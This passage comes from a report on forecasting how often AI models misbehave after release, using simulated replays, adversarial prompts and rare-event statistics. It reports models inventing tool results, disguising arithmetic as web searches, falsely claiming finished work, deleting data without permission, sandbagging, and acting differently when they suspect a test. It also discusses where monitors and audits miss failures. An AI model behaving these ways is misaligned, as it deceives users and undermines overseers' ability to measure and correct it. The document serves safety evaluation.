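| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
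| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning suggests is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

The simulation predicted the tripling of false claims about tools almost exactly, whereas using the last release's rate as the forecast would have missed it. The simulation's largest error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The observed rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. The forecast also implied that the behaviour would nearly disappear, but it tripled.

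The result also depends on how the test scores a forecast. If a forecast gives a behaviour the probability p, and the grader then flags K of N real replies, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. For rare behaviours, the penalty for missing by a given factor is proportional to how common the behaviour turns out to be. Missing by a factor of three costs a hundred times as much at 300 per 100,000 as at 3. One common category can therefore decide the comparison. Without fabricated facts, the last row of the table, the total would have favoured the simulation. This is also why a single wrongly entered rate had mattered so much. The mistaken 74 was further from the observed 322.3 than the simulation's 127.2 was, while the correct 267.7 was much closer.

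The simulation is more useful for anticipating large changes in a rate than for estimating a stable one. Its forecast was more accurate than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of about 1.5 or more, but in only three of the nine where it changed little. A developer cannot know beforehand which group a category will fall into, but probably cares more about missing a large change than about a small error in a stable rate.

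### Converting scores on adversarial prompts

The Challenging Prompts are a good test of the common assumption that users provoke fewer failures than testers do. If the assumption is true, a model's failure rate on these prompts is an upper bound on its failure rate in use. The published figures cover 36 combinations of four models and nine categories. In 31 of them, the failure rate on the prompts was about 44 to 1,300 times the rate in use, which makes the bound too loose to be useful for forecasting.

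In the other five combinations, the model's failure rate on the prompts was zero or rounded to zero, but the model still broke the rule in real use. GPT-5.4, for example, had a failure rate of 0.0% on prompts about non-violent crime but broke that rule in 11.4 of every 100,000 real replies. A small set of prompts can easily produce no failures by chance, so these results don't refute the assumption, but the score cannot serve as a bound without an allowance for sampling error.

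To turn the scores into usable forecasts, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category on a logarithmic scale:

log(real rate) = α × log(failure rate on the prompts) + β

α and β were estimated from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then applied to GPT-5.4. With only three earlier models, the fitted line can reflect chance variation. For sexual content, the three models failed on 5.4%, 6.6% and 3.9% of the prompts, and their real rates were 69.4, 53.0 and 88.7 per 100,000. The model with the highest failure rate on the prompts had the lowest real rate, so the fitted α is negative, at about −0.96. When GPT-5.4 failed on 6.7% of the prompts, up from 3.9%, the line predicted that the real rate would fall to 53.9, but it rose to 110.2. Assuming that a higher failure rate on the prompts meant a higher real rate would have predicted the right direction.

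The line for non-violent crime had the opposite problem. Its slope was positive, and GPT-5.4's near-zero failure rate was far below any in the earlier data, so the forecast was 0.7 per 100,000 when the observed rate was 11.4. Overall, the converted forecasts were too low in seven of nine categories. They were much closer to the real rates than the raw scores were, but they no longer usually erred on the high side. The simulation's forecasts were closer than the converted ones in six of the nine categories.

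### Errors that partly cancel

A forecast can be wrong because the conversation openings are old or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. Having a released model replay its own conversations leaves only the error from the simulated environment.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replies and the software that serves users, and says it has since fixed this.

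The two errors appear to have partly offset each other in the study's forecast of hateful content in GPT-5.2. The forecast from GPT-5.1's conversations was 27.6 per 100,000, which was 1.55 times the observed rate of 17.8. The simulated starting rate for GPT-5.2 was 14.3, which appears to come from the model replaying its own conversations. If so, the old openings raised the forecast by a factor of 1.93 (27.6 / 14.3), while the environment lowered it by a factor of 1.24 (17.8 / 14.3). If the engineers had fixed only the environment, the forecast would have been about 1.93 times the observed rate.

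The conversation openings may matter for hateful content because they contain the old model's replies. The old model, GPT-5.1, produced such content about twice as often as the new one, GPT-5.2. A new model may be more likely to comply when it continues a conversation in which the old one has already complied. Users may also send more such requests to a model that accepts them. Either effect would pull the forecast towards the old model's rate. All three forecasts for hate lie between the old rate and the new one, which fits this explanation, but the study does not test it.

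The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week within a single release than from one release to the next, although changes to the instructions that OpenAI gives its models may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from the previous model's entire deployment, and now think that using only the most recent ones might have been better.

### Can one release's error correct the next forecast?

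A developer whose harassment forecast for one release was too low by some factor could multiply the next forecast by that factor. Williams and colleagues did not try this. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their published rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour and model | Forecast | Observed | Observed / forecast | Forecast × previous model's factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment, GPT-5.1 | 38.6 | 70.4 | 1.82 | – |
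| Harassment, GPT-5.2 | 29.2 | 56.0 | 1.92 | 53.3 |
| Harassment, GPT-5.4 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.74 | 70.0 |
| Hate, GPT-5.1 | 20.2 | 38.0 | 1.88 | – |
| Hate, GPT-5.2 | 27.6 | 17.8 | 0.64 | 51.9 |
| Hate, GPT-5.4 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.55 | 16.2 |

The correction would have worked very well for harassment. The GPT-5.2 forecast would have been 5% too low instead of almost 50% too low, and the GPT-5.4 forecast would have been 10% too high. Because these errors go in opposite directions, the corrected forecasts don't provide a bound.

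For hate, the correction would have failed twice. The GPT-5.1 forecasts for hate and harassment were too low by nearly the same factor, so a developer had as much reason to raise the next hate forecast as the next harassment forecast. But the original hate forecast for GPT-5.2 was already too high, and raising it would have made it almost three times the observed rate. Correcting for that error would then have lowered the GPT-5.4 forecast from 25 to about 16, when the observed rate was 39. The second failure is more dangerous because it would have made a rise look like a slight fall.

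Outside harassment, carrying a factor forward to the next release would rarely have brought the forecast closer to the observed rate. It would have done so in only four of the 18 possible cases across the nine categories, and two of those four are the harassment cases above. Chance explains some of the failures. For instance, extremist content in GPT-5.2 had a rate of 0.8 per 100,000, or about two replies in the whole sample, which is too few to estimate a factor. Chance is a less likely explanation for hate, where the forecast for GPT-5.2 implied about 55 flagged replies in 200,000 and the grader flagged about 36.

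A more limited correction would adjust only for the environment. Before releasing GPT-5.4, a developer could compare GPT-5.2's replay of its own conversations with its real record. For hate, this gives the factor of 1.24 from above. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast by that factor gives 31, which is closer to the observed 39 than either 25 or 16. For harassment, the same method gives 54 against an observed 63. But across all 27 forecasts, the correction would have helped in only about half. It assumes that the environment distorts the new model's behaviour as much as the old one's, and it cannot correct for a change in the openings.

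A correction factor also no longer applies once the developer changes the method that produced it. In the GPT-5.6 system card, the safety report that accompanies the model, OpenAI forecast about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had substantially changed its simulation by then. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations in the new version, the median error for forbidden content was only a factor of 1.2. Multiplying 8.6 by the old factor of about 1.8 could therefore have corrected for an error that OpenAI had already removed.

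### Did the model notice the replay?

Replayed conversations were much harder to tell from real use than conventional tests were. GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each conventional test as evaluations, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations, close to its 5.38% for real ones. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people informally testing ChatGPT or asking for help with school assignments.

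The team also searched the model's reasoning for signs of awareness. GPT-5.2 explicitly considered whether someone was testing its alignment in 0.018% of real conversations, and in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs on two groups of alignment tests. It reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76% of test runs, depending on the test. On all three measures, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones. If stated awareness tracks actual recognition, recognition could have changed the model's behaviour in replayed conversations only slightly, in either direction.

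Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because an unreleased model cannot safely edit live files or send real messages. The team therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested the realism by showing a judge model one real and one simulated continuation and asking which was real. When the simulating model had no extra information, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool calls and read-only connections.

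Later models are harder to forecast by replaying past tasks because they more often show awareness of being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of its runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the earlier models in the original work. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, the replay exaggerates its improvement over Sol. OpenAI checked this by dropping every task on which either model had voiced suspicion, and Astra still received about 57% fewer flags than Sol. That check cannot rule out suspicion that neither model voiced.

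### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's conversation logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from volunteers who used older ChatGPT models for free in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat replay correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

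Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. They found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 would be compatible with a real rate of about 1 to 110 per 100,000. That precision is enough to separate rare behaviours from common ones but rarely enough to decide on a release. The old conversations led to calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although none of the models that wrote the original replies tended to do this.

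The forecasts were worst for six behaviours involving tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. Sheahan and Carroll report errors for these behaviours about 37 times those for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all the misalignment categories, unless the two figures use different measures. WildChat contains little of this kind of use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

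Outsiders also cannot usually read a model's private reasoning. When the grader could not see it, the average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for presenting uncertain information as certain, where a reply can look equally confident whether or not the model had doubts.

### Who has checked the forecasts?

All of these comparisons come from OpenAI, which built the models, the simulator and the graders. The GPT-5.4 study preregistered its tests and reported the one that failed, which makes selective reporting less of a concern. But it covers only three releases in one model series, and the forecast was blind for only one of them.

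The conversations also leave out much of the models' use, because Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, developers who reach the models through their own software, temporary chats, users who do not share their data and, as mentioned earlier, conversations with attachments. People who opt out of sharing data may well have more sensitive conversations. The same grader was used before and after release, so it may miss the same violations both times. The search for new kinds of misbehaviour found none in GPT-5.4's real conversations, but it also relied on a language model to detect them.

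Developers have not always checked their forecasts against behaviour after release. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 based on GPT-5.4's conversations. By the time it published the GPT-5.6 card, it had changed the simulation so much that it considered it infeasible to compare the forecasts fairly with the real rates. It said it would prioritise such comparisons in future. Developers could keep these comparisons possible by retaining a working copy of the old simulator and grader until they have measured the real rates.

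In the GPT-5.6 card's one comparison for coding agents, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw an increase of similar size when its employees used the model. This was easier than forecasting the behaviour of a wholly new model, because some of the replayed conversations came from an almost finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

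These checks are also possible only for models that a developer goes on to use. If a company withholds a model because it forecasts bad behaviour, nobody learns whether the forecast was right. The published record therefore over-represents forecasts low enough to permit a release, and the errors found among them are more likely to be underestimates.

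## How can failures too rare to appear in testing be bounded?

Most of the behaviours that OpenAI forecast occurred often enough to count, at about 1 to 320 per 100,000 replies. Some failures matter even if they are far rarer. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of producing even one case, yet a billion real conversations would contain about 100.

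### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system fails in a share p of cases. The chance that n independent tests all come back clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ ln(20) / n ≈ 3/n

If the rate were any higher, more than 95% of such tests would have found a failure. Here the number of tests puts an upper bound on the rate, which is the reverse of the earlier 1/ε result.

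One million conversations without a failure give an upper bound of 3 failures per million, or 3,000 in a billion uses, though the true number could be zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that we cannot tell from a sample without failures whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Lowering the bound to one in 10 million would take 30 million clean conversations, or other evidence such as the past record of similar systems. A single failure among the million would raise the bound to 4.7 per million. Fixing that failure would not bring the bound back to 3 per million, because the fixed model is a new system that has not yet been tested.

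The derivation assumes that each test is a separate random draw from deployment, that the system responds as it would in use, and that the grader misses nothing. The table shows the upper bound after a million clean conversations when one of these assumptions is false.

| Departure from the assumptions | Upper bound per million |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Some inputs are up to 5 times as common in use as in the test | 15 |
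| 1% of real inputs are of a kind that the test omits | about 10,000 |
| The grader catches only 20% of failures | 15 |
| The model recognises 90% of the tests and never fails in those | 30 |
| The conversations come from 10,000 users with 100 each, and each user's conversations either all fail or all pass | 300 |

Distribution shift causes the problems in the second and third rows. It can also change the right response to an input, and then a clean test under the old standard gives no bound under the new one. All the departures in the table raise the bound, so a developer who still reports 3 per million understates the possible risk. The increases also compound, so if some inputs are five times as common in use and the grader catches only 20% of failures, the bound is 75 per million.

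A shift can also make failures rarer. If the test prompts provoke failures at least as often as real prompts do, 3 per million remains a valid upper bound but may be much too high. False alarms do not affect this bound, because the grader flagged nothing.

### A threshold for unknown kinds of failure

The 3/n bound requires a definition of failure that a grader can apply. Before examining GPT-5.4's real conversations, Williams and colleagues also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur above a certain rate. They assumed that their auditors would find any new type that appeared at least 10 times in the sample. They allowed for up to 10 new types and a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% per type. The detection threshold is the rate θ at which a type would have only that chance of appearing fewer than 10 times:

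P(fewer than 10 occurrences in N replies) = 0.05 / 10 = 0.005

For rare events, this probability depends only on the expected number of occurrences, N × θ, and it falls to 0.5% when that number is 20. N is about 700,000, so the threshold for θ is 20 / 700,000, or about 2.86 per 100,000.

With one possible type and one occurrence needed, the same formula reduces to 3/n, or 0.43 per 100,000. Allowing for ten types raises this to 0.76, so most of the increase comes from requiring ten occurrences. The threshold applies to each type separately, so a billion replies could contain 28,600 cases of one undiscovered type, or 286,000 cases in total if ten types were all just below the threshold.

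The sample came from the second and third weeks of GPT-5.4's real use, so this bound depends much less on a match between test and deployment. It instead assumes that the auditors notice every type of failure that occurs at least ten times in the sample. Ten cases in 700,000 replies is one in 70,000, and an automated search has to find them and recognise that they belong together. If the auditors needed 50 occurrences to notice a pattern, the threshold would be 10 per 100,000. If some kind of deception always looked like an honest mistake to them, they could miss it however often it occurred.

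There is little evidence that the audit has good recall. Williams and colleagues ran it retrospectively on a simulation of GPT-5.1 and found that it would have discovered calculator hacking before release, but they consider this limited evidence because it concerns a single, relatively common behaviour. Planting failures at known rates, as Canale proposed for alignment audits, would be a stronger test.

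### Forecasting from near misses

Two models can both pass a thousand tests even if one came much closer to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this closeness by estimating each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply to it will show the unwanted behaviour. This probability is above zero even for a query that the model almost always refuses. They use the highest probabilities in a small sample of queries to estimate how high the probabilities will go in a larger one.

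The method starts by measuring the elicitation probability p of each evaluation query and converting it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p. The ten highest scores show how quickly queries become rarer as the score increases. In a sample of 1,000, for example, the highest score marks roughly the top 0.1% of queries and the tenth highest the top 1%. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to these ten points:

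ln(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b

To forecast the worst of n deployment queries, they extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score back into a probability.

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. Then −log p has fallen from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. One query in 10,000 should therefore reach 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 3 in 100,000, and one in 100,000 should reach about 4 in 10,000.

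The straight line is an assumption. Extreme value theory shows that the largest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns, and the line is correct for one of them, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues justify this assumption partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training.

The researchers first tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They then generated 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant and forecast the highest probability that any set would make a model choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as resisting a shutdown. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution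 to all the evaluation queries instead of only the highest-scoring ones.

| Worst case forecast | Average error, in powers of ten | Forecasts that were too low | Log-normal: error | Log-normal: too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances | 1.7 | 34% | 2.4 | 72% |
| Misaligned answers, groups of ten questions | 0.10 | 21.5% | 0.14 | 80% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. Since 72% of the forecasts for dangerous substances were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. The errors for misaligned answers are smaller partly because many of the probabilities were already high, and a probability cannot exceed 1. For single questions where no evaluation prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the average error was 0.19.

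The forecasts tended to be too high, which is the cautious direction for a release decision. Jones and colleagues compare the 34% of forecasts that were too low with the 50% they would expect from an unbiased method, but this comparison understates the bias. The forecast is the level that one query in n exceeds, and the highest of n random queries exceeds that level 63% of the time. Someone who knew the true distribution and used the same rule would therefore have been too low in 63% of cases. In a separate experiment on choosing between two models to search for harmful prompts, the forecasts were also slightly too high on average, and more so the further they extrapolated.

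Still, a forecast that is too low a third of the time is not an upper bound. To be 95% sure of covering the worst of n queries, a developer would have to read the fitted line at one query in 20n. In the example above, with 10,000 deployment queries, this raises the forecast from about 3 in 100,000 to 8 in 10,000. The higher figure still accounts only for chance in which queries arrive, not for errors in a line fitted to ten points.

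Total risk can also be high even when every query's risk is low. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%. Forecasts of total risk from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method.

Jones and colleagues drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, so they did not test the forecasts under distribution shift. Attackers who adapt their queries to the model could make the forecasts too low. The experiments also extrapolated by a factor of at most about 1,000, while a deployed model may answer billions of queries.

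### Provoking failures and reweighting them

Measuring small elicitation probabilities is expensive, because a harmful reply may appear only once in thousands of attempts. In most of their experiments on dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues avoided this by calculating the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which leaves out every other way of giving the same information. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead use *importance sampling*. They sample from a version of the model that produces harmful replies more often, then correct for the difference:

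estimated harm rate = (1/N) × Σ [p(y) / q(y)] × h(y)

Here p(y) is the original model's probability of writing reply y, and q(y) is the unsafe version's. N is the number of sampled replies, and h(y) is 1 if a grader judges the reply harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in 10, and each harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original. Among 500 replies from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful, and each counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. The original model's estimated rate of harmful replies is then 0.05 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful replies.

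Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by weakening the internal activity associated with refusal. They keep this version close to the original model, for example by letting the original write the later part of each reply. In tests on five open models with 313 harmful queries, the estimates generally agreed with those from direct sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. About 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000.

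Direct sampling had already shown that testing one reply per query can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply, but across 10,000 random replies per query, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

Small changes in wording also had a large effect. Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender was 5 × 10⁻¹² for the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high, but direct sampling confirmed the general pattern. With 100 replies per query, Phi-4 gave a harmful reply to 5% of the original queries and to 31% of their worst rewordings. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be far too low when a user words the same request differently.

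Angell and colleagues also used estimates for 30% of 7,725 rewordings to accurately predict the worst risk among the other 70%. But the split was random and left rewordings of nearly every original query in both groups, so the groups differed much less than new users' queries would differ from the tested ones.

### When the sampling misses a region

Importance sampling can give a precise estimate that is much too low. Suppose a model reveals dangerous information openly in 1 of 10,000 replies and hides it in a short story in another 4, so the true rate is 5 in 10,000. The unsafe version used for sampling reveals the information openly in 10% of replies but writes the story only once in a million. A sample of a few thousand of its replies would almost certainly miss the story, so the reweighted estimate would be about 1 in 10,000.

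A sample of 500 replies will contain about 50 open answers and almost certainly no story. Each open answer has a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate is about 1 in 10,000, with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 1.3 in 10,000. An evaluator could not tell from this sample that the true rate is five times as high. A story will appear in about one in 2,000 such samples. Its weight is 400 (4 in 10,000 divided by 1 in a million), so the estimate will jump to about 80%. The method is *unbiased*, meaning that the estimates averaged over all possible samples equal the true rate, but about 1,999 out of 2,000 evaluators will get an estimate that is much too low.

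Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, explain why the usual checks fail here. The spread of an importance sampling estimate depends on how evenly the sampling model covers the different ways in which an event can happen:

variance = (μ² / N) × [(1 − r) / r + χ² / r]

Here μ is the true probability, r is how often the sampling model produces the event, and χ² measures how unevenly that model covers the event. In the example, χ² is about 64,000, so the true standard error is 36 times the rate being estimated. An evaluator who has seen only open answers would calculate a χ² of zero and a standard error of 13%. Yang and colleagues write that observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

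One method retrains a copy of the model to make the event more common, guided by a signal the evaluator chooses, and penalises the copy for moving too far from the original. Its developers tested it on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million in GPT-2, a small language model, 128 replies per estimate were enough to keep 95% of the estimates within a factor of about 16, averaged across events.

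These results depend on a guiding signal that covers every way the event can happen. If the event is an AI agent gaining extra permissions and deleting data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding any attempt to issue a delete command. Including attempts that lack the permissions only wastes samples. But if the agent could also destroy the data by overwriting it, the signal would not cover that method, and their penalty could not correct for the omission. A proxy task has the same weakness when a system can succeed without it.

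Searching for rare inputs instead of rare replies can also produce estimates that are too low. Wu and Hilton warn that importance sampling will probably not give a positive estimate if the search finds no input that triggers the behaviour. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this often happens for the rarest targets, so the estimate is zero.

Wu and Hilton also tried a method that does not require finding a trigger. It splits the model's internal activity into two uncorrelated parts, assumes they are independent, and recombines them across samples. About 65,000 samples then give over 4 billion artificial combinations, a few of which may produce the rare output. Importance sampling was more accurate in their tests. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, uncorrelated parts need not be independent, and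 the resulting errors on rare events are mainly overestimates.

Direct sampling can reveal a missed region if failures there are common enough. In the example, 10,000 replies from the original model would include at least one story 98% of the time. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 direct samples per query, but left out queries where none of those samples was harmful. Their comparison is therefore little evidence of how accurate the estimates are for probabilities far below 1 in 10,000, where importance sampling is most needed.

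Evaluators can get a guaranteed bound by drawing a tenth of the replies from the original model and the rest from the other model. No reply can then be more than ten times as likely under the original as under the mixture. If 500 replies from the mixture contain no story, the mixture's rate of stories is at most 3/500, so the original model's rate is at most ten times that, or 6%. Fifty replies from the original model alone would have given the same bound. Angell and colleagues instead mix the two models word by word, which ensures that every reply the original could write remains possible. But the limit on how much more likely a reply can be under the original than under the mixture then multiplies with each word, and becomes too large to be useful for long replies.

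## When does an argument from conservative assumptions hold?

To show that a failure rate is below one in 10 million, evaluators need about 30 million tests without a failure, which few can run. Developers can instead argue that the true rate is no worse than something they have already measured. They might say that the test was harder than deployment, that the testers had advantages users lack, that the new system is no worse than the old one, or that they set every uncertain quantity to the pessimistic end of its range. Each argument replaces an unknown quantity with a known one, on the assumption that the known one is at least as bad. This is a bridge assumption, and the argument fails if it is wrong.

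### A test that is harder than deployment

Suppose evaluators measure a failure rate on difficult inputs and conclude that users will see a lower one. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, state when this follows. They divide inputs into types, so the failure rate in each setting is an average of the system's failure rates by type, weighted by how common each type is in that setting. The system must fail equally often on a given type in both settings, as the density-ratio bound also required, and the types that are more common in the test must have higher failure rates than the others.

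For example, hostile prompts might make up half of a test and 5% of deployment, with ordinary prompts making up the rest. If the model fails on 4% of hostile prompts and 0.2% of ordinary ones, the test rate is 2.1% and the deployment rate is 0.39%, so the argument holds. But if the developer trains the model on hostile prompts until it fails on only 0.1% of them, the test rate drops to 0.15% and the deployment rate to 0.195%, so the argument fails because the ordinary prompts are now the harder ones. The first premise can also fail, for instance if the testers use well-known hostile prompts and users invent new ones.

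Evaluators often don't know the tested system's failure rates by type, only that certain types caused more trouble in earlier systems. Salako and colleagues point out that the ordering then holds only for expected rates, which are averages over the systems this one might turn out to be, so the tested system may be an exception.

A valid bound can also mislead people about progress. Suppose an update to the original model halves its failure rate on hostile prompts to 2% but raises its failure rate on ordinary prompts to 0.5%. The test rate falls from 2.1% to 1.25% and is still an upper bound, but the deployment rate rises from 0.39% to 0.575%. This effect may be one reason OpenAI's adversarial prompts correctly predicted the direction of change in only 16 of 27 cases.

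### Testers with advantages that users lack

The second argument is about what people could do with a system. Its premises are that skilled testers tried to cause a particular harm and failed, and that for every method a user might try, the testers had tried one that works at least as well. The second premise is plausible if the testers had a version of the model that never refuses, and the users are hobbyists with a monitored chat window and no better tools.

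Even if each tester is better equipped than each user, the testers can miss a flaw that users find, because there are far more users. Suppose 20 testers each have a 5% chance of finding a way past a safeguard, and 100,000 users each have a 0.01% chance. Each tester is 500 times as likely to succeed as each user, but the chance that at least one tester succeeds is only 64%, while at least one user is almost certain to. So there is a 36% chance that the testers find nothing and the developer releases a system whose safeguard will almost certainly fail. Users also have more time, and their tools improve after release, so capability tests need a margin to allow for users eliciting more from the system than the testers did.

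The argument does not work for a model that acts on its own, because there is no human user to compare the testers with, and the model might deliberately underperform. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, have outside experts review them, and halt development if the justification is inadequate.

### A new system that is no worse than the old

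The third argument applies an old system's clean record to its replacement. This requires confidence that the replacement is no worse, and there is usually some doubt. Safety researchers, including Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and Kizito Salako, have developed *conservative Bayesian inference* to include that doubt in the calculation. An early statement of the method, *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), starts from "the inevitability of uncertainty" about safety claims.

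Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a *prior*, a probability for every possible failure rate, and updates it with evidence. When a system has had no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and few people can justify a complete one. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this level". The result is then calculated from the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs.

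*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works through an example for self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A company wants 95% confidence that its car does no worse than this rate, p. Before road testing, the company is 90% confident that the car is at least a hundred times safer, with a rate no higher than ε = p/100.

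The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% at exactly ε, the worst rate that still meets the company's goal. It puts the other 10% just above p, because a much more dangerous car would soon have had a fatal crash, whereas a slightly unacceptable one can easily have a long clean record. After n miles without a death,

confidence = 0.9 e^(−εn) / (0.9 e^(−εn) + 0.1 e^(−pn))

This approach reaches 95% confidence after about 69 million miles, while the classical method, which uses no prior beliefs, requires 275 million. The difference comes entirely from the company's initial confidence. If that confidence had been 10% instead of 90%, the car would have needed 476 million miles. No amount of clean driving can support a limit stricter than ε, because the company stated no belief about lower rates.

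The least favourable prior changes if someone dies. With one death, supporting a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles requires 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a standard analysis that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. The least favourable prior now puts the 90% prior probability at the lowest rate the company considers possible, one death in a million billion miles. A death would be extremely unlikely at that rate, so it is strong evidence that the car is one of the unsafe ones.

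### Adding the old record

Now suppose the old version has driven 69 million clean miles, and the company is 99% confident that a new version is no worse. It has no separate belief about how safe the new version is. The least favourable prior consists of three possibilities:

- Both versions meet the goal, with a rate of ε (89%).
- Both are just above the limit p (10%).
- The old version is nearly perfect, but the new one is just above the limit (1%).

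The clean record reduces the weight of the second possibility from 10% to 4.7%, because cars at the limit would have had a 53% chance of at least one death. It barely changes the other two. The confidence that the new version is within the limit is therefore 0.883 / (0.883 + 0.047 + 0.01), or 93.9%. The table shows how this result depends on confidence in the improvement. The last column gives the figures Zhao and colleagues report, and the middle column comes from their formula.

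| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Confidence in the new version before it drives | Clean miles it then needs for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 0 |
| 99% | 93.9% | about 19 million |
| 80% | 73.8% | about 170 million |

If the company is only 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more clean miles than the old one did. This is because the company started with a direct 90% belief that the old version met the goal, which is stronger than the belief that the new version is probably no worse. If the company could justify the same direct belief about the new version, it could ignore the old record and would need only 69 million miles.

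A longer clean record on the old version can reduce confidence in the new one. In an example from Salako and colleagues, with slightly rounded rates and 95% confidence in the improvement, confidence in the new version peaks at about 94% after 529 million clean miles on the old one. By their formula, it falls to 89% after 7.55 billion miles and below 0.1% after 100 billion. As the clean record grows, the old version becomes more likely to be nearly perfect, and the 95% confidence in the improvement doesn't rule out the new version being unacceptable in that case.

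Whether that is reasonable depends on why people think the new system is better. Suppose a company replaces a program with one built by a more careful process, because past products of that process were usually better. If the old program is exceptionally good, the new one could well be worse. But if the new system is the old one plus an independent monitor that can only trigger a safe stop, it should be no worse, however good the old one was. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) calls this *unconditional improvement*. Under this assumption, confidence no longer falls as the clean record grows.

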